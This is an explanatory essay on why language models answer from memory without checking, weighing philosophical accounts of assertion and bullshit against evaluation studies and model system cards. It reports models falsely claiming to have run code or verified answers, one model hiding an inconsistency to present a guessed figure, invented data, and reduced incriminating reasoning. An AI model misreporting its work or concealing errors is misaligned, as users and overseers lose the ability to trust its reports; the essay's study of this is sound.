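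The models' scores improved greatly when software applied the best threshold to their stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with high penalties, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But always abstaining would have scored zero, so the improvement is weak evidence that the confidence was informative. The four models in the *Nature* study of hallucination abstained more as the penalty rose, though not nearly enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models were largely insensitive to penalties stated in a prompt, but that training with different penalties produced models with different levels of caution.

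A model might ignore the stakes because it can't work out what they imply. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that some models have this difficulty. Seven models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or give up points to use an expert's answer. At the highest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert scored −0.5, while a wrong answer of their own scored zero. They still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Four models asked at least 12 percentage points more often when a small deduction was introduced.

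All seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when given the accuracies and costs, they chose the better-scoring option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, the models chose it 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. A model that doesn't search more when the stakes rise may therefore have miscalculated, so its behavior is poor evidence about whether it registers doubt. Supplying the expected scores is an imperfect remedy, because in a test of three models, a table of scores made their own answers less accurate, by 6 to 36 points in one version.

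These models also asked for help far too often, the opposite of the fault in the clerk example. All seven still asked more often when they were less confident. They seem to have had some useful information about their own reliability, but adjusted their threshold for asking poorly to the stakes.

Changes in wording can have large effects, but it is often unclear what they changed. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier claim by the assistant lowered abstention by 32 points for a Gemma model when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 points for gpt-oss. That user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the model may have been responding to the request rather than the pressure. A cleaner test for the clerk would change one word at a time, for example by adding "currently" to the question.

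The table below gives the results that each explanation predicts for a set of counties. Some have a new clerk who took office after the model's training, and in the rest the model reliably names the clerk from memory. Explanation (c) has two forms, one in which the model's doubt has some influence on its tool calls and one in which it has none. In the second form, changing the stakes or the wording would produce the same results as under (b), so an evaluator would need evidence from the model's activations to tell the two explanations apart. The direct question has a similar weakness, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were poor at stating when they needed a tool, even where a probe could predict it.

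| Test | (a) Cannot check | (b) Cannot tell when to check | (c) Registers doubt but answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced check:** the model must search before it answers | It still gives many wrong names | It gives the new clerks' names | It gives the new clerks' names |
| **Direct question about need:** "Would you need to search for this?" | No clear prediction | "Yes" about equally often for both groups | "Yes" more often for the new clerks, if the doubt affects what the model states |
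| **Changed stakes:** a wrong name costs much more | Any extra searches correct few names | Any extra searches fall equally on both groups | Extra searches fall mainly on the new clerks, if the doubt affects tool calls |
| **Changed wording:** the question adds "currently" | Any extra searches correct few names | Searches rise equally for both groups | Searches rise mainly for the new clerks, if the doubt affects tool calls |

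## Is answering without checking a form of dishonesty?

When a model names last year's county clerk as the current one without searching, its answer is false. The answer is also unsupported, because nothing in the model's context shows that the old clerk is still in office. If the model adds "I confirmed this on the county's website", it also falsely claims to have checked.

These faults can occur separately. If the old clerk had won re-election, the model's answer would have been right but still unsupported. If the model had searched and found an outdated website, it would have had good grounds for a wrong answer. A model could also falsely say it had opened the website and still give the right name.

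Only the claim to have checked misreports the model's own conduct. It is also the easiest to test, because an evaluator only has to read the log of tool calls to see whether the model opened the website, while checking the name requires the county's current records. But reading the log won't verify every such claim, since a model that says it double-checked a sum may have done so without a tool.

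### Asserting only what one knows

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one rule governs assertion, or flatly stating that something is so, which is to assert only what you know. Part of his case rests on lotteries. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets, and a friend who hasn't seen the result tells you that your ticket lost. He is almost certainly right, but you could fairly object that he didn't know. Given the odds, he was entitled to say only that it had almost certainly lost.

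By Williamson's rule, the model should not have named the old clerk, because nobody can know something false. The answer would probably break the rule even if the old clerk were still in office, since the model would have given the same name whether or not the clerk had changed. A test that scores only correctness would count that lucky answer as a success.

The model can follow the rule without searching. It could give the name and add that its information predates the last election, which it might know. So the rule mostly constrains how the model words its answer. Whether to search still depends on how much a check would help and how bad a mistake would be.

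One objection to the rule that people should assert only what they know is that it is too strict, because someone who repeats outdated information from an official website breaks it through no fault of their own. Williamson replies that a person can break a rule without deserving blame. For language models, the larger difficulty is that knowledge is usually thought to require belief, and it is unclear whether models believe anything.

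The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who tells her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe what she says, but she seems to do nothing wrong in saying it. Lackey concludes that a speaker needs good enough grounds for an assertion, whether or not she believes it. This suggests that we can ask about a model's grounds without settling whether it has beliefs.

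In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) similarly evaluates a model's statement by whether its forcefulness matches the evidence available to the system, without attributing mental states to the model. In one of his examples, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo. The model had no access to a clock but replied that it was 3:47 PM. When questioned, it said that it couldn't know the time. Şenol and colleagues define epistemic honesty similarly, as a disposition to make claims in proportion to one's justification, and their Epistemic Honesty Quotient measures part of it.

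DeVilling also explains that good calibration helps the user only if the model's wording conveys its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, which is perfect calibration. If every reply reads "The answer is X", the user cannot tell that three in ten are wrong.

### Not caring whether it is true

In the essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. Liars have to pay attention to the truth because they are trying to hide it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt thinks such a speaker still misleads people. In a passage quoted in Language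 Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", since he seems to be trying to tell us how things are but isn't.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They call speech "soft bullshit" if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and "hard bullshit" if the speaker also intends to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They leave open whether ChatGPT produces the hard kind, because they are not confident that chatbots have intentions. But they think it produces at least the soft kind, because if it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it does have them, its design directs them towards producing convincing text.

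On this account, the wrong name for the clerk is soft bullshit, but so are "Lima" as the capital of Peru and the new clerk's name when the model has just read it on the county's website. Wyatt reports this objection in *Output first*, attributing it to Gunkel and Coghlan, who want an account on which models produce bullshit only some of the time. Because it treats checked and unchecked answers alike, the soft bullshit account can't help to explain what is wrong with failing to check.

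Gunkel and Coghlan also object that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth. The evidence on abstention supports them. GPT-5-mini, for instance, mostly declined to answer questions it would have got wrong. A defender could reply that tracking the truth is different from caring about it, since a skilled bullshitter says many true things. If so, we can no longer predict much about how a model behaves from calling it "indifferent".

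Wyatt proposes judging the output instead of the process behind it. On this account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. If you want to know whom to write to and the model names last year's clerk, the answer is bullshit because it doesn't help you. A correct name given by luck does help, so it isn't bullshit, even though the model had no better grounds for it. Wyatt says weak evidence makes an assertion more likely to be bullshit but isn't enough by itself. The account is therefore more useful for judging the answer than for finding out whether the model checks.

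### Can a model without beliefs be dishonest?

Some critics think these labels don't apply to language models at all. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* argues that Frankfurt's framework presupposes a speaker who can know and care about things, and that language models are not such speakers. Fisher raises a related worry. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and if a model likewise doesn't say anything in the full sense, it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

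Fisher's solution is to define bullshitting without mentioning minds. In her sense, a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth or falsity. A model that fits explanation (b) seems to meet this definition when it names the old clerk, because it can't detect that its memory is unreliable here. Explanation (c) is harder to classify. If the model's activations carry information that the name is doubtful, then the model has arguably made some assessment, and the fault is that the assessment doesn't affect its answer.

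She also argues that models can bullshit but need not. In October 2023 ChatGPT told her a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of this. It seemed to Fisher that the system had begun to check its claims, though she couldn't tell what had changed. Two replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a lasting change. But if she is right, a search tool that the model actually uses would be another way to stop the behaviour.

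Lying is harder to establish. On the traditional definition, lying means stating something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. Explanation (c) doesn't meet this definition, even if we grant that models have beliefs. A model might estimate that its memory of the clerk's name is only 60% reliable and still rate that name as more likely than any other, in which case it doesn't believe the name is false.

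Researchers at Anthropic describe an honest model as one whose text is truthful to the best of its own knowledge. By that standard, a model that fits (b) is honest but mistaken. A common test called MASK leads to a similar conclusion. It elicits a model's stated belief, then measures whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure, so a model that names the old clerk every time would pass.

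DeVilling's phrase "polite liar" is therefore misleading, as he partly concedes when he writes that the behaviour is not deception. He blames training that rewards confident, agreeable answers, and claims the ratings used in this training carry no information about truth. This claim is too strong because raters recognise some errors, though they would probably miss a wrong name for a county clerk.

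If the critics are right that models have no beliefs or aims, we should call them liars or bullshitters only loosely. The name the model gave would still be false and unsupported, and if the model claimed to have looked it up, the log would still show that it hadn't.

### What developers ask for

Developers' written standards cover both overconfidence and false reports of work. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, its Claude models should be "calibrated and transparent" about their confidence and reasoning. The constitution also lists "Being honest about what you did and didn't do" among good professional habits.

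OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives the rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst reply, below both a hedged wrong answer and no answer. It also tells the model not to mislead users, either by stating falsehoods or by selectively leaving things out.

Someone about to mail a legal form to the county clerk would probably look up the name first if the model mentioned that it might be out of date, so the model should have mentioned it under OpenAI's rule of thumb. Neither rule requires a model to look everything up, so a model could comply by flagging the uncertainty and leaving the check to the user. Falsely claiming to have searched would break both companies' standards, even if the name was correct.

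### Claims of checks that never happened

The best-known outside study of models' false claims about their own work is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. Transluce tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run it. In one conversation the model claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. In another it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime, and when the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, it blamed a copying error.

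A model could make these claims without aiming to deceive. A human programmer doing the same task might well have used a laptop, and a model that learned from human writing may add such details because they usually accompany that kind of answer. Transluce also pointed out that o3 could not access its hidden reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had reached an answer, it might have had no record to consult, so some of its false accounts may reflect a missing ability to report its reasoning.

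The most detailed recent figures on unsupported claims and false reports of work are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July.

| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes | A confident answer that the model's reasoning does not support | "A surprising number" of cases, with no rate |
| Monitoring of use inside Anthropic | An answer that seriously misleads about the computation behind it | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions |
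| About 3,200 simulated sessions | Claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't | Similar to or lower than three other Claude models |
| Data analysis with planted flaws | Not reporting the flaw | No failures |
| Unfamiliar command-line tool | Guessing a command instead of reading the documentation | Close to the best possible score |

In some cases from training, the model clearly claimed to have checked its answer. One case involved a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, the model essentially guessed that problems like this usually have the answer B. It then told the user that, looking at the pattern, only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, though its private reasoning contained no such analysis. A tool log couldn't have exposed this, because the supposed check didn't require a tool. The evidence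 was in the private reasoning, which may not record all of the model's computation.

A case from internal monitoring looks more like concealment. The model calculated 3,300 when answering a multiple-choice question about a company's working capital, but that was not among the options. It tried to guess the answer key and chose 3,600. In its reasoning, it noted that showing the total for current liabilities would reveal the inconsistency, and decided to leave it out. It then presented 3,600 as the result of the calculation. The purpose of the omission is explicit in its reasoning, so we don't have to infer it from the final answer.

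The rate of under 0.01% is weak evidence that the model rarely makes false claims of having checked. It counts only cases at least as serious as the working-capital example, and its denominator includes completions in which the model had nothing to misreport. To estimate how often the model makes such claims, we would need to know how many of its answers included a claim to have checked, and what share of those claims were false.

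The audit of simulated sessions comes closest to that, because one of its measures is "false completion claims". An AI investigator set up each scenario, and another Claude model, Mythos 5, scored the behaviour. Anthropic cautions that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. They can show that Opus 5 is no worse than its predecessors, but not how often a user would see a false claim.

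The test with the unfamiliar tool measures checking more directly. A colleague gives the model a command that would not have worked and asks it to do something similar. The model should read the documentation before it runs anything that could change the system. Opus 5 did this almost perfectly, and better than any earlier Claude model. But people who tried the model before release complained that it made overconfident claims and invented data, often followed by theatrical retractions. During training it once wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" and then submitted a program without running it. A high score on a test where an unchecked command could do damage evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will check elsewhere.

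Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into short written descriptions, to look for signs that the model internally represents invented content as invented. In some conversations where the model made up facts, the descriptions indicated that it did. This would fit explanation (c) better than (b). However, monitoring had already flagged the conversations as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model. The descriptions are also generated text, so they could be wrong.

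### Who runs the tests

Anthropic designed and ran most of these tests itself. It also used one of its own models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the assessment with internal records, so that review was not independent. According to the review, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and Opus 5 can pass on claims from other AI agents without verifying them. Anthropic published these criticisms and revised the text.

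The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research. When the model had to continue work that was already compromising such research, its reasoning and output disagreed in 1.6% of cases, compared with 15.6% for Mythos 5. This is the closest thing to an outside measurement in the document, but it doesn't cover claims of having checked a fact.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't separate false reports of work from other misbehaviour, so we can't tell whether Astra makes fewer of them. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If that trend continues, evaluators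 will catch fewer cases like the working-capital one by reading what the model wrote, and will have to rely more on tool logs.

Independent tests with simulated tools also provide some evidence. In Soni's study, for example, glm-4-9b credited answers to a tool that, according to the log, it had never called.

### Do false claims reveal more about disposition?

All three explanations for the wrong name remain possible if the model didn't check and said nothing about it, but a lack of ability is a weaker explanation if the model falsely claimed to have checked. A model that is bad at searching can still report that it didn't search. It can tell this from the conversation, which normally contains every tool call it has made, without knowing how reliable its memory is.

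There are exceptions. The model may have lost access to part of the record, as o3 had, or it may be relaying another agent's claim. An evaluator can test for these exceptions by asking, right after the answer, "Did you call a search tool in this conversation?" If the model correctly answers no, it was able to report its own conduct. A single false claim could be a lapse, but if the model also falsely claims, unprompted, that it searched, and does so across many similar conversations, it has a disposition to misreport.

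A model's honesty about whether it checked a source is separate from its tendency to check. A model could answer every question about county clerks from memory and admit it each time, while another could search on every question and exaggerate how much it had read. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved substantially at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour, but a model could improve in that way without checking more often.

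A model's false claim to have checked a source can also hide that it didn't. A user who reads "I confirmed this on the county's website" has less reason to visit the website, and a rater who sees only the final answer may score it above one that honestly says "from memory". An evaluator who relies on the model's account would count a search that never happened, so it is safer to count checks from the log and score the account's accuracy separately.
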